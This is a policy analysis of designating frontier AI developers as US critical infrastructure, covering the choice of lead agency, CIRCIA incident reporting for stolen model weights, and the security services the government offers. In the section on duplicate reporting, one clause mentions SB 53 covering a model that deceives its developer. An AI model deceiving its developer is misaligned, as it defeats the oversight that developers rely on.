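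The comparison is loose because the Department of Energy assessed itself, while auditors assessed the food agencies. But it is consistent with what officials in other sectors said about sector work becoming a side duty. A designation for AI should therefore name both a department and a specific office with its own staff and budget.

### CISA's reduced capacity

CISA had lost nearly 1,000 people by mid-2025, according to media reports cited by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026) in a letter asking GAO to study the cuts. Paubox, an email security company citing court filings, reports that layoffs in October 2025 then hit the Stakeholder Engagement Division, which manages relations with the sectors.

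The agency is hiring again. In September 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, said at least 250 people had tentative job offers and were waiting for security clearances and other final steps, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. These hires are meant to rebuild core teams, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). In June the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told lawmakers that CISA planned to recruit roughly 600 people over the next year. If nobody else leaves, the 250 would replace about a quarter of those who had left by mid-2025, and the 600 about three-fifths.

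The budget proposed for fiscal 2026 would have made the losses permanent. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress gave CISA $2.87 billion for fiscal 2025. For 2026, the administration requested $2.38 billion and a cut in full-time staff from 3,294 to 2,324. In March 2026, the House passed a bill with $2.6 billion, while a Senate committee report recommended nearly $2.9 billion.

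Among CISA's main operating programmes, cybersecurity would have lost the most money, but those that do the work of a lead agency would have lost the largest shares of their budgets. Funding for stakeholder engagement, which covers CISA's work with the sectors, would have fallen from $99.7 million to $37.5 million, and funding for analysing risks across sectors from $133.9 million to $36.4 million. The infrastructure security budget would have grown, but only because the request moved $237.8 million there from an office that would have closed. Without that transfer, it would have shrunk by more than half.

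CISA still has no permanent director, although the administration has nominated LoSapio. The agency has also been cutting its workload. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that the agency dropped six free security assessments in September. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that it began a year-long review of its services in October.

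How much CISA's staffing matters for AI depends on the size of the sector. If the designation covered six frontier developers and CISA assigned four people to each, the team of 24 would be about 1% of the reduced workforce in the 2026 request. CISA could find 24 posts, but it might struggle to fill them with people who understand both AI training and foreign espionage. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a sector that also includes data centres, chip factories and dedicated power equipment, which would need far more people than CISA can currently spare.

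### The five candidates

The table rates each candidate as lead agency for a small group of frontier developers. The ratings are judgements based on the agencies' existing work, since none has led an AI sector.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Developers' trust | Access to intelligence | Powers over developers | Staff | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Strong on networks, weaker on AI models | Fairly good | Moderate | Very few | Rebuilding | Few |
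| Commerce | Strong on testing models | Probably the best | Limited | Export controls | Small AI centre | Promotes the industry and polices its exports |
| Treasury | Strong on finance, weak on models | Little tested | Good on financial threats | Very few | Few AI specialists | Its banks are developers' customers |
| Energy | Strong on computing and guarding secrets | Fairly good | Good | Very few | Large national laboratories | Wants AI companies as research partners and tenants |
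| Defense, including the NSA | Strong on cyber operations | Uneven | The best | Contract terms | Large | Buys AI and exploits software flaws |

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants an "AI-specific" lead agency that would develop security standards with companies and other agencies. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the group's report, told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense for the role. She cited its legal mission, its experience with eight other sectors, and its ability to coordinate across the government, which matters because AI will be widespread in finance, energy and public services. Her argument is good if the sector covers AI broadly, but weaker if it covers only a handful of companies whose main problem is protecting secrets, because CISA would coordinate with the other sectors even if another agency led this one.

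CISA has few powers it could use on an AI developer. It can issue binding security orders to civilian federal agencies, and it can subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable systems. It once had more authority over chemical plants, but that programme lapsed in 2023, even though the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Plants had used the programme to check staff for links to terrorism, and GAO found they cannot search the terrorist watchlist on their own. AI developers would want similar help screening staff for ties to foreign intelligence services, and they could also lose it if the law behind it were temporary.

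**Commerce.** The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of the government most focused on testing frontier models. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. It is part of NIST, which writes standards and does not regulate, and this helps explain why companies talk to it. But CAISI is small and has little experience responding to intrusions. Another part of Commerce enforces export controls, so developers might hesitate to disclose a leak that could lead to an export investigation. A written information barrier between the two offices would help.

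**Treasury.** The June 2026 executive order gave the Treasury a part in building the classified benchmark for frontier models. The Treasury has long been the lead agency for the financial sector and understands what happens when banks rely on the same few suppliers, but protecting the weights of an unreleased model is much further from its usual work.

The Department of Energy's national laboratories run some of the world's most powerful computers and have protected nuclear weapons secrets for decades. No other civilian department has as much experience keeping advanced research from foreign states. But Energy wants AI companies to work with its laboratories and build data centres on its land, so it may not want to press them about security. It also represents the power companies that those data centres depend on.

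**Defense and the NSA.** The NSA knows the most about the foreign hackers who would try to steal model weights, and its director already decides which models count as covered frontier models. The Defense Department can also write security requirements into contracts. But the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so it is a poor choice as the company's confidential adviser. The NSA also uses software flaws to spy on other countries, so a developer that reports a serious flaw would have to trust the agency to help fix it rather than keep it secret for its own use.

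For a small subsector of frontier developers, Commerce is the best choice if CAISI gets its own security staff. CAISI understands the models, and CISA would contribute its experience with incidents under existing law. The NSA could supply intelligence without managing the government's relationship with developers. If Commerce gets no new security staff, or if the sector also includes data centres and chip factories, CISA should lead.

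### The expected turf war

Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that trying to choose a formal lead for AI security would set off a fight between agencies. The Commerce and Treasury departments have had more prominent roles than CISA in the administration's AI policy, but CISA has the infrastructure experience. Hayden saw the same problem when officials tried to create a space sector. Everyone in government had to agree on the lead agency, which made the documents very hard to finish.

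In March 2026, Andersen advised letting working relationships rather than formal designations decide who takes charge, which might avoid the fight over the lead role. This makes sense in a sector like energy, where officials and companies have known each other for years. In a new AI sector, however, one developer might call the NSA and another CAISI, while Anthropic would have good reason to avoid the Pentagon. If the same group had attacked all of them, officials might take days to notice. A new sector therefore needs a formal lead more than an old one does, although Andersen is right that a designation achieves little if companies don't trust the agency.

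Existing co-lead agencies have had trouble sharing the job, which weakens the case for settling the contest that way. In transportation, the Coast Guard did not provide its own answers to GAO's 2023 questions, although the sector's plan names it as one of the Department of Homeland Security's representatives. The two agencies that lead the government facilities sector disagreed about whether voluntary participation was a problem. They also said that before the 2021 act they could not make their partners, even federal ones, provide information for risk assessments. In food and agriculture, GAO made three recommendations in November 2026 to the health department, which accepted them all, and two to the Agriculture Department, which rejected both. Neither department can overrule the other, so some of the sector's gaps may remain.

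The Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that President Trump announced in October 2026, is another candidate, but it probably could not lead an AI sector under current law, which reserves the role for a federal department or agency. It could still coordinate the agencies involved or settle their disputes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the task force, which could help developers get warnings about foreign spies. CISA's absence from public discussion of the task force is a bad sign for this coordinating role, because CISA would have to work with whichever agency led the sector.

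The White House also seems unlikely to give a lead agency new powers. When it announced an executive order and an agreement with AI companies on 29 September, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The designation should name one lead agency and give the others specific jobs. If Commerce leads, the document could require the NSA to brief it on threats to developers, and CISA to help with intrusions. GAO notes that the FBI already leads counterintelligence investigations across all sectors, so it would investigate thefts of model weights. The document should also say which official settles disagreements. The FBI may want to watch an intruder for another week to identify who sent them, while the developer wants to cut off access that night.

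## Reporting cyber incidents to the US government

A lead agency will usually learn of a model's theft only if the developer reports it. As of early December 2026, AI developers have no general duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. Only federal civilian agencies must do so for now, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The 2022 incident-reporting law, CIRCIA, will extend the duty to private companies once CISA finishes the rule implementing it. As proposed, that rule would cover OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not the government designates AI as a sector.

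### What CIRCIA requires

CIRCIA requires covered entities to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. They must also send an update promptly if they learn something substantially new. CISA's rule cannot shorten the 72-hour deadline.

An incident report must describe the affected systems, the weaknesses the attacker exploited, the defences in place and the kinds of information the attacker probably obtained. CISA then has 24 hours to share it with the appropriate lead agencies, so an AI lead agency in the Commerce Department would see it. CISA must also send anonymised warnings to others at risk. But if it warned of an attack on a store of frontier model weights, the few developers that own one could probably guess the victim.

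The law sets no automatic fine for failing to report an incident. Under its U.S. Code provisions on noncompliance, CISA's director can ask a company about an incident it seems not to have reported. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena and then refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue. A court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Federal contractors also risk losing government work through suspension or debarment (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

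This enforcement process depends on CISA hearing about the incident from someone other than the company. Customers and journalists notice ransomware attacks, but if someone quietly steals model weights, possibly nobody outside the company knows except the thief. The threat of a subpoena is therefore weakest for weight theft, the incident that matters most for frontier AI.

The rule is also more than a year late. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. Mascellino found it still pending on 10 November, and it had apparently not been published by early December. The White House review can take up to 90 days (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*), so it could last until 30 December. Even after the final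 rule is published, companies' duties start only on the dates it sets.

The final text of the rule is not public, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, published by the law firm Wiley in October, says it is unclear how much CISA changed the 2024 proposal. Any analysis of who must report therefore has to rely on that proposal.

### Two ways to become a covered entity

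CISA's proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would cover organisations in a critical infrastructure sector that are too large to count as a small business, and smaller ones that meet a criterion written for a particular sector.

The Small Business Administration sets a different size limit for small businesses in each industry. When CISA made its proposal, the limit for software publishers was $47 million in annual receipts, normally averaged over five years. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025. Even if it had received nothing in the previous four years, its average would be $2.6 billion, about 55 times the limit. Anthropic's revenue of several billion dollars in 2025 also put it far above the limit.

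**Sector criteria.** For information technology, the proposal lists four kinds of company that must report whatever their size:

- those that knowingly provide or support technology for the federal government
- those that sell, license or maintain software with certain powerful kinds of access to computers or networks, or software that depends directly on such components
- those that make or integrate operational technology
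- those that perform functions related to internet domain names

OpenAI meets the government-supplier criterion through its Pentagon contract. Anthropic's status is less certain because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Both companies may also meet the software criterion. Their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, can run commands and change files on a customer's computer, which seems to count as "direct or privileged access" to computing resources. It is less clear whether a chatbot that only returns text in a browser meets this criterion.

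These details would matter more if CISA dropped the size test, as many participants urged at its June 2026 town halls. CISA did not commit to doing so, according to Fein and colleagues. Without that test, OpenAI would still have to report because it supplies the government. Whether Anthropic had to report could depend on its remaining federal customers, or on how a lawyer describes Claude Code.

A frontier lab with no products could avoid the reporting requirement under either version. The Small Business Administration generally measures research companies by headcount, with a limit of about 1,000 employees. A lab of 200 people could train a model that a foreign state badly wants, sell nothing, and still legally be a small business. Revenue thresholds in AI safety bills leave the same gap.

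CISA's proposal has no criterion for frontier AI labs, but CISA has room to add one. When it explained whom the law lets it cover, CISA gave the example of an organisation with sensitive intellectual property whose compromise could seriously harm national or economic security. Such an organisation could qualify even if stealing that property would not help anyone disrupt infrastructure. This description fits a frontier lab well.

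### What a designation would change

Designation would do little to change whether CIRCIA covers large AI developers, because they are already in a critical infrastructure sector.

CISA interprets "in a critical infrastructure sector" very broadly. It relies on the plans that government and industry wrote for each sector in the mid-2010s, which include restaurants, cemeteries and casinos, so a company can be in a sector without owning anything critical. CISA's examples of organizations outside every sector include law firms, think tanks and political parties. A company that develops software and sells access to it over the internet fits easily in the information technology sector, whether or not it joins the sector's council.

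CIRCIA might not cover a new AI sector. The U.S. Code defines a covered entity as one in a sector "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21" (PPD-21), which President Obama issued in 2013. PPD-21 listed 16 sectors, and NSM-22 kept the same 16 when it replaced the directive in 2024. If a president added a seventeenth, a company that belonged only to the new sector could argue that Congress had not required it to report.

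The argument has some legal support, though no court has settled the point. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a statute that cites another by title or section number normally adopts that statute as it stood when the reference was enacted, while a reference to a general area of law includes later changes. CIRCIA cites PPD-21 by number. But the court was discussing references to statutes, not presidential directives. The Homeland Security Secretary could also approve changes to the sectors under PPD-21, so the government could argue that Congress adopted a list it knew would change.

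Creating an AI sector could weaken the reporting duty. If the President moved frontier developers out of the information technology sector and into the new one, their lawyers could argue that the developers no longer belonged to a sector on the 2013 list. This argument would probably fail, because a company can belong to several sectors, but it could delay enforcement of a subpoena for months. The President could prevent this by including a sentence in the designation that says developers remain part of the information technology sector. Making AI a subsector of information technology would also avoid the problem.

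A drafter who wants frontier developers to report incidents should therefore start with CISA's rule. The agency may amend the rule after publication, with public notice and comment, and could add a criterion for any company that holds the secret weights of a frontier model. That would cover a small lab that sells nothing, without requiring a new sector or law. If Congress itself creates the sector, it can replace the reference to PPD-21 in the same bill.

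### Stolen weights, hour by hour

Suppose an intruder copies a developer's best unreleased model over a weekend. The files fill two terabytes, and the developer has no hardware limit on outgoing data. The developer's service never slows down. The table assumes that CISA's final rule matches its proposal and has taken effect, and that the developer has shares registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

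| Time | What happens | What it means for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | A monitor flags a large transfer, which may be an engineer's backup | No deadline yet |
| Monday, 15:00 | Staff find that someone used a stolen login to copy the weights | The 72 hours begin |
| Monday, 20:00 | Staff lock the intruder out | The 72 hours keep running |
| Wednesday, 17:00 | Executives decide that the theft matters to investors | The SEC deadline of four business days begins |
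| Thursday, 15:00 | Staff still don't know how the intruder got the login | The CISA report is due anyway |
| Friday, 15:00 | CISA has had the report for a day | The lead agency must have access by now |
| Next Tuesday | The news becomes public | The SEC filing is due |
| Next Thursday | Investigators trace the login to a hacked cloud supplier | The developer must promptly update CISA |
| Next Friday, 12:00 | The developer pays the thief not to publish the weights | CISA must hear of the payment by Saturday noon |

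An incident qualifies if it meets any one of four tests in the CISA proposal. The theft meets one because it causes a "substantial loss of confidentiality", which CISA says a meaningful theft of data would typically do. It does not meet two of the others, a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations and a disruption of business, because everything keeps working.

The remaining test covers unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider, another outside data host or a supply chain. The developer discovers on the second Thursday that the theft meets this test too. The test doesn't require a substantial loss, so a developer that rents its computers would have to report even a minor intrusion that came through its cloud provider. The cloud provider would have to report only if it is a covered entity and itself suffers a serious enough impact.

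On Monday afternoon, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to require a report, even if staff have not confirmed the cause. The developer also cannot delay its report because the FBI wants to watch the intruder, since CISA says that working with law enforcement does not excuse or delay a report.

CIRCIA's three-day reporting deadline is too slow to contain a theft of model weights. The weights may be gone before anyone notices, and if the same group is targeting several developers, the others could lose theirs before the first report is due. CIRCIA reports would mainly help explain how the attack worked. To get a warning within an hour, developers would need an agreement among themselves or a term in a government contract.

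If the theft happened today, the CISA rows would be voluntary. Other laws would leave large gaps:

| Law | In force in early December 2026? | Deadline | Would this theft count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | No, it awaits the final rule | 72 hours | Yes |
| SEC rule for public companies | Yes | Four business days after deciding the incident is material | Yes, if material |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, unless someone dies or is injured |
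| New York's RAISE Act | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not |
| Defence contract clause | Yes, where a contract includes it | 72 hours | Only if the incident affects defence information or certain critical support |

The SEC's incident disclosure rule is meant to protect investors. It applies to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not to a private lab until it becomes a reporting company. The filing is public, so attackers can learn from it that the company has detected the breach, although the Attorney General can delay the filing when disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Filings also include little about how the attackers got in, and companies have good reason to leave those details out.

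California's SB 53 specifically mentions theft of a frontier model's weights, but it counts the theft as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. None of the law's other triggers covers a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. California would therefore learn of the theft after someone had used the model to kill or injure people, if investigators could trace the harm back to the theft.

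The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, had a broader test that would have required developers to report stolen weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it much closer to California's law, so New York may not require developers to report a silent theft.

In early December 2026, none of these laws would require a private developer without the defence clause in its contracts to report that a foreign state had stolen its best model. This is a better argument for finishing the CIRCIA rule than for creating a sector.

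### What would still go unreported

**Distillation** probably falls outside the rule. CISA defines a cyber incident as something that actually jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority". A rival that asks a model a million questions through paid accounts gets answers the developer chose to sell. It may be breaking its contract, but the weights stay secret and the service keeps running. The proposal also says that violating consumer terms of service is not, by itself, a "cybersecurity threat". That exclusion is part of a different definition and does not mention business accounts, so it does not settle the question, but it suggests that Congress and CISA had hackers in mind. A distiller that used stolen customer accounts would come closer to a reportable incident.

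Near misses are more clearly excluded. The U.S. Code leaves out events that "imminently, but not actually" put a system at risk. CISA's examples include blocked phishing messages, failed attempts to gain access, and missing passwords that the company cancels before anyone uses them. This exclusion prevents many trivial reports from hundreds of thousands of organisations. It suits frontier AI badly, because a spy service that fails at one developer will presumably try the next, and the failed attempt shows how it would do so. There are so few developers that the lead agency could handle reports of serious near misses. The law already lets companies send these reports voluntarily, with the same legal protections as required reports, so a designation could include a request for them without new legislation.

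The rule is less clear about insiders. CISA says that an employee who gains unauthorised control of a system through a gap in the company's own safeguards could trigger a report if the damage is great enough. The case of an engineer who is allowed to open the weights but unlawfully takes a copy to a competitor is harder to classify. The better reading is that the company must report it, since the competitor has the weights either way, but a company that would rather settle the matter privately could argue otherwise. CISA should add this case to its examples.

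CIRCIA does not apply when an employee memorises a training technique and describes it to a rival in person, because the leak does not involve an information system. A reporting rule that covered such leaks would be hard to write. CIRCIA also exempts tests that the developer commissions, so a company that hires experts to try to steal its weights does not have to report it if they succeed.

### The objection that companies already report too much

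Industry's main complaint is that CIRCIA adds to an already large number of reporting requirements. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), published in July, found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations for private organisations, from 37 agencies and across nine sectors. Of these, 80 contained potentially duplicative reporting requirements, at least 125 in total. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security had counted 52 cyber reporting requirements, according to Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline ‘Hodgepodge’ of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023). GAO's 125 also includes duties such as filing cybersecurity plans, so the two figures do not show that the burden has more than doubled.

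The complaint has substance. In an earlier GAO report from March, also called *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), industry representatives said that overlapping rules created redundant work. *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom* relays their concern that duplicate reports take resources away from responding to an attack. During the first three days of an intrusion, the engineer who understands the logs may be the only person who can answer the government's questions.

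CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. Fein and colleagues note that the 2024 proposal named no existing rule that met this standard. The federal forum where regulators coordinate their cyber rules has been dormant since late 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026), but this can't be checked until the rule's text is published.

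The objection is weaker for frontier developers than for banks, whose sector already has 15 regulations that CISA's proposal might duplicate. No other law in the table gives the government a prompt and confidential account of a silent theft from a private AI company. Reporting would also be inexpensive. CISA estimated that a covered entity with one reportable incident would face an average cost of about $4,140. Reporting the theft of a frontier model would take far more of lawyers' time, but the cost would still be trivial compared with the model's value.

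A more serious concern is whether CISA can use the reports. The agency expected more than 200,000 reports by 2033 and asked for 122 more full-time staff to run the programme, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*. It has since shrunk. A report of stolen model weights could sit in the same queue as a report of a ransomware attack on a car dealer, unless the form has a box that sends it directly to a specialist.

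The reports will also be worth stealing, because each one describes a developer's defences and how an attacker got past them. Some town hall participants warned about the danger of collecting such details in one place. The law requires CISA to protect reports to at least the government's "moderate" standard, the middle of three levels, but CISA should protect frontier developers' reports at the high level.

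CIRCIA's exception for similar reports applies only to reports made to federal agencies, so a developer that has reported an incident to California will still have to report it to CISA. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, but CIRCIA would not currently qualify because it covers cyber incidents and leaves out other dangers in SB 53, such as a model that deceives its developer. To avoid more duplicate reporting, a designation should require the lead agency to use the copy of the report it receives from CISA and to ask developers only for what CISA's form leaves out, such as near misses and large distillation campaigns.

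## Obtaining government security services

A developer that reports an intrusion will expect help in return. US agencies offer infrastructure owners many security services, most of them free, and AI developers can already get most of these because they belong to the information technology sector. But these services offer little protection against a foreign intelligence agency willing to spend years recruiting an employee or tampering with a server.

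### What owners can get now

Federal law lets CISA give technical help and incident response to any non-federal organisation that asks, whatever its sector. The law also lets CISA alone decide whom to help. Designation might therefore give a developer higher priority, but it would not entitle the developer to any of these services.

| Service | Provider | Who is eligible | Can a frontier developer get it now? |
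|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | CISA | Governments and infrastructure owners | Yes |
| Security assessments | CISA | Governments and infrastructure owners | Yes, but CISA dropped six types in September 2026 |
| Protective security advisors | CISA's regional offices | Infrastructure owners | Yes |
| Incident response | CISA and the FBI | Any victim, if the agency agrees | Yes |
| Exercises | CISA | Infrastructure owners, though anyone can download standard scenarios | Yes |
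| Threat intelligence | CISA, FBI, NSA and ISACs | Everyone for public alerts, selected partners for the rest | Partly |
| Security clearances | Department of Homeland Security | Selected staff of infrastructure companies, nominated by a federal official | Yes, for a few people |
| Defence industry services | NSA | Companies with defence contracts or non-public defence information | Only with defence work |
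| Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation | CISA | Federal civilian agencies | No |

For vulnerability scanning, a company gives CISA a list of its internet-facing addresses. CISA regularly probes them for known flaws and sends the company a report. This can catch a forgotten, unpatched server, but it cannot show what an intruder or employee could do inside the network.

Protective security advisors deal mainly with buildings. An advisor visits a site, looks at its fences, entrances, cameras and backup power, and suggests improvements. A developer with its own data centre could benefit from such a visit, but one that rents computers would need the data centre's owner to request it.

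The company stays in charge of incident response. CISA's analysts help it find the intruder and repair the damage, while the FBI tries to establish who was responsible.

CISA has also worked with AI companies without needing a designated AI sector. In 2024, it ran exercises for them through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its programme for planning with industry. The exercises led to a guide on sharing information about AI incidents. In CISA's press release for the guide, the security chief of Stability AI, which makes image-generating models, described the company's partnership with the programme.

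A security clearance lets an employee attend classified briefings, but not repeat them to colleagues without clearances. If the engineer who runs the company's network has no clearance, the employee who was briefed may be unable to explain why the engineer should change anything. Agencies can avoid this problem by removing details about their sources and giving the company a version that employees without clearances can read.

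### The claim about federal monitoring

According to CyberScoop, designation opens access to "federal systems like Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation". The wording is the reporter's, though it appears beside comments from Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official.

Designation would probably not give AI companies access to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a programme for civilian federal agencies. The programme gives agencies tools that list the devices and users on their networks and look for weaknesses, then sends summaries to a dashboard at CISA. The laws that define critical infrastructure and set out the review of sectors do not extend the programme to private owners. A developer can buy similar tools commercially, and may prefer to, since joining the federal programme would give the government a continuously updated picture of its network.

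### What the NSA and FBI offer

The NSA publishes advisories that anyone can use, but its direct services are mostly for the defence industry. These include blocking connections to known malicious websites, finding flaws in a company's internet-facing systems and sharing intelligence that is not public. OpenAI, Google and xAI won Pentagon contracts in 2025, which should make them eligible. Anthropic's eligibility depends on how much of its defence work survives its dispute with the Pentagon. A lab with no government customers would not qualify, even if spies were likely to target its model.

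NSA web pages also list a Super Intelligence Security Center, apparently the successor to the AI Security Center that the agency set up in 2023. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's usual term for advanced AI. The centre could help developers outside the defence contracting system, but it is unclear from the name alone who can use it.

A company does not need a defence contract to get help from the FBI. The bureau's field offices brief companies on foreign spying and investigate suspected theft, and its InfraGard programme shares warnings with vetted people who work in critical infrastructure, including information technology. Staff can learn from these services how to recognise an approach from a foreign agent, but the services do not include a counterintelligence team that works with a lab every day.

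### The AI information-sharing center

President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed the Department of Homeland Security to create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Seven months later, at an industry event, Nick Andersen of CISA described an "ongoing policy dialogue" about the center and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He also said the administration wanted to "get that relationship right", Cybersecurity Dive reported. No launch was publicly known by early December 2026.

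Officials have not made clear who the centre is for. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan called for it to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors, which suggests its members would be hospitals, banks and utilities. Andersen, however, spoke of supporting the AI industry. A hospital needs to know that someone has found a way to trick its scheduling assistant, while OpenAI needs to know that a spy who failed at Anthropic is now applying for jobs at OpenAI. Developers will not discuss threats like the second in front of thousands of members, so a single centre would need a small closed group for them.

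*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology ISAC (IT-ISAC), argued for using the existing centres instead of creating a new one. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that answer, but a special interest group within it, like the one food companies used, could start much sooner than a new organisation.

Developers and the government can also share information without a centre. CNAS (2026) noted in March that the administration relies heavily on voluntary collaboration under the 2015 information-sharing law. In the example CNAS gave, Anthropic detected a cyberattack that used its model through its own monitoring. The government could not have known about the attack as early unless the company chose to tell it.

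### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

The June 2026 executive order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. If three companies' models find the same flaw in a widely used program, its volunteer maintainers may receive three reports and waste time checking each one. Under the order, the clearinghouse is to coordinate the searches, confirm that flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the fixes.

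The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, about two weeks late. It coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that officials had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The second omission is serious because attackers could exploit a leaked list of confirmed, unfixed flaws.

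In August, CISA and the Treasury released a reporting tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps check whether a flaw is real, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

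AI developers mainly provide help to Gold Eagle by contributing models and findings, though they benefit from the repaired software along with everyone else who uses it. Gold Eagle might close a flaw that a thief would otherwise use to enter a lab, but it would not stop a thief who bribes an engineer.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The closest known cooperation between frontier developers and the NSA happened without a designation. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and both companies told the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been under way since the summer and that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

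The NSA asked the companies to stop their cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, found that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, Google had almost halted its cryptography research in November and OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had made discoveries that affected encryption in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to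 disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

This covered much of what supporters of designation want from a partnership, including early warning, private discussion and a coordinated announcement. The agencies' statement even listed AI developers separately from "our critical infrastructure providers". But the public accounts mostly describe the companies giving the government information and showing restraint. They do not mention the NSA vetting the companies' staff, checking their hardware or testing their defences, although theft was one of the agency's main concerns.

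The case may also be unusual because the NSA makes and breaks codes, so it had its own interest in these discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption "a little bit of special case". A small lab that is only worried about a spy may find the NSA harder to reach.

The terms of the cooperation were also unclear. The Reuters report described proposals to require government clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and to give the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Some non-American researchers could be barred from seeing their own classified work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research. The companies' joint statement also warned that slowing legitimate work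 would not stop adversaries. A designation with published terms could at least establish what the NSA may ask for and how a company can object.

### What a defence against a state needs

Most of the services in the catalogue help with the lowest of RAND's security levels. A developer defending against a capable state needs four things that these services barely provide.

| Need | What the government offers now | What is missing |
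|---|---|---|
| Personnel vetting | Clearances for selected staff | A lawful way to check everyone who can reach the weights |
| Counterintelligence | FBI briefings and investigations | A standing team that knows each lab and its staff |
| Hardware checks | General advice on suppliers | Inspection of chips, servers and network equipment for tampering |
| Tested isolation | Scans and some assessments | Long, realistic attempts to get the weights out |

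Personnel vetting is the largest gap. Montgomery (2026) told Congress that North Korean operatives had got inside Fortune 500 companies by stealing identities, using AI and posing as IT workers. Security clearances are a poor remedy because the government grants them to give people access to its own secrets. If 200 people can access a model's weights and five of them hold clearances, the government has checked only 2.5% of the people who could steal them. Many of the others may be foreign citizens, who are normally ineligible for a clearance. Nuclear plants can get FBI criminal record checks on staff because Congress requires them. AI developers would probably need a similar law, although these checks would not reveal a well-trained spy.

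**Hardware checks** have weakened. According to Montgomery, a joint government and industry task force on technology supply chains expired in January 2026 and was still waiting in April for the Department of Homeland Security to act. Buying American equipment is not enough, since the Chinese group Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine US telecommunications networks through flaws in Cisco routers.

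A government team could test isolation by placing a decoy file the size of a model's weights on the protected network and spending several months trying to get it out through hacking, bribery and planted equipment. The developer would learn which defences fail, and no real model would be exposed. The NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories have people who could do this, but the catalogue lists no such service.

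Developers have asked the government for some of the security help they lack. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) proposed classified channels between AI labs and the intelligence agencies, faster clearances, and new security standards for the computers that train and run models. It wanted the government to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset", but its security proposals did not depend on making AI a critical infrastructure sector.

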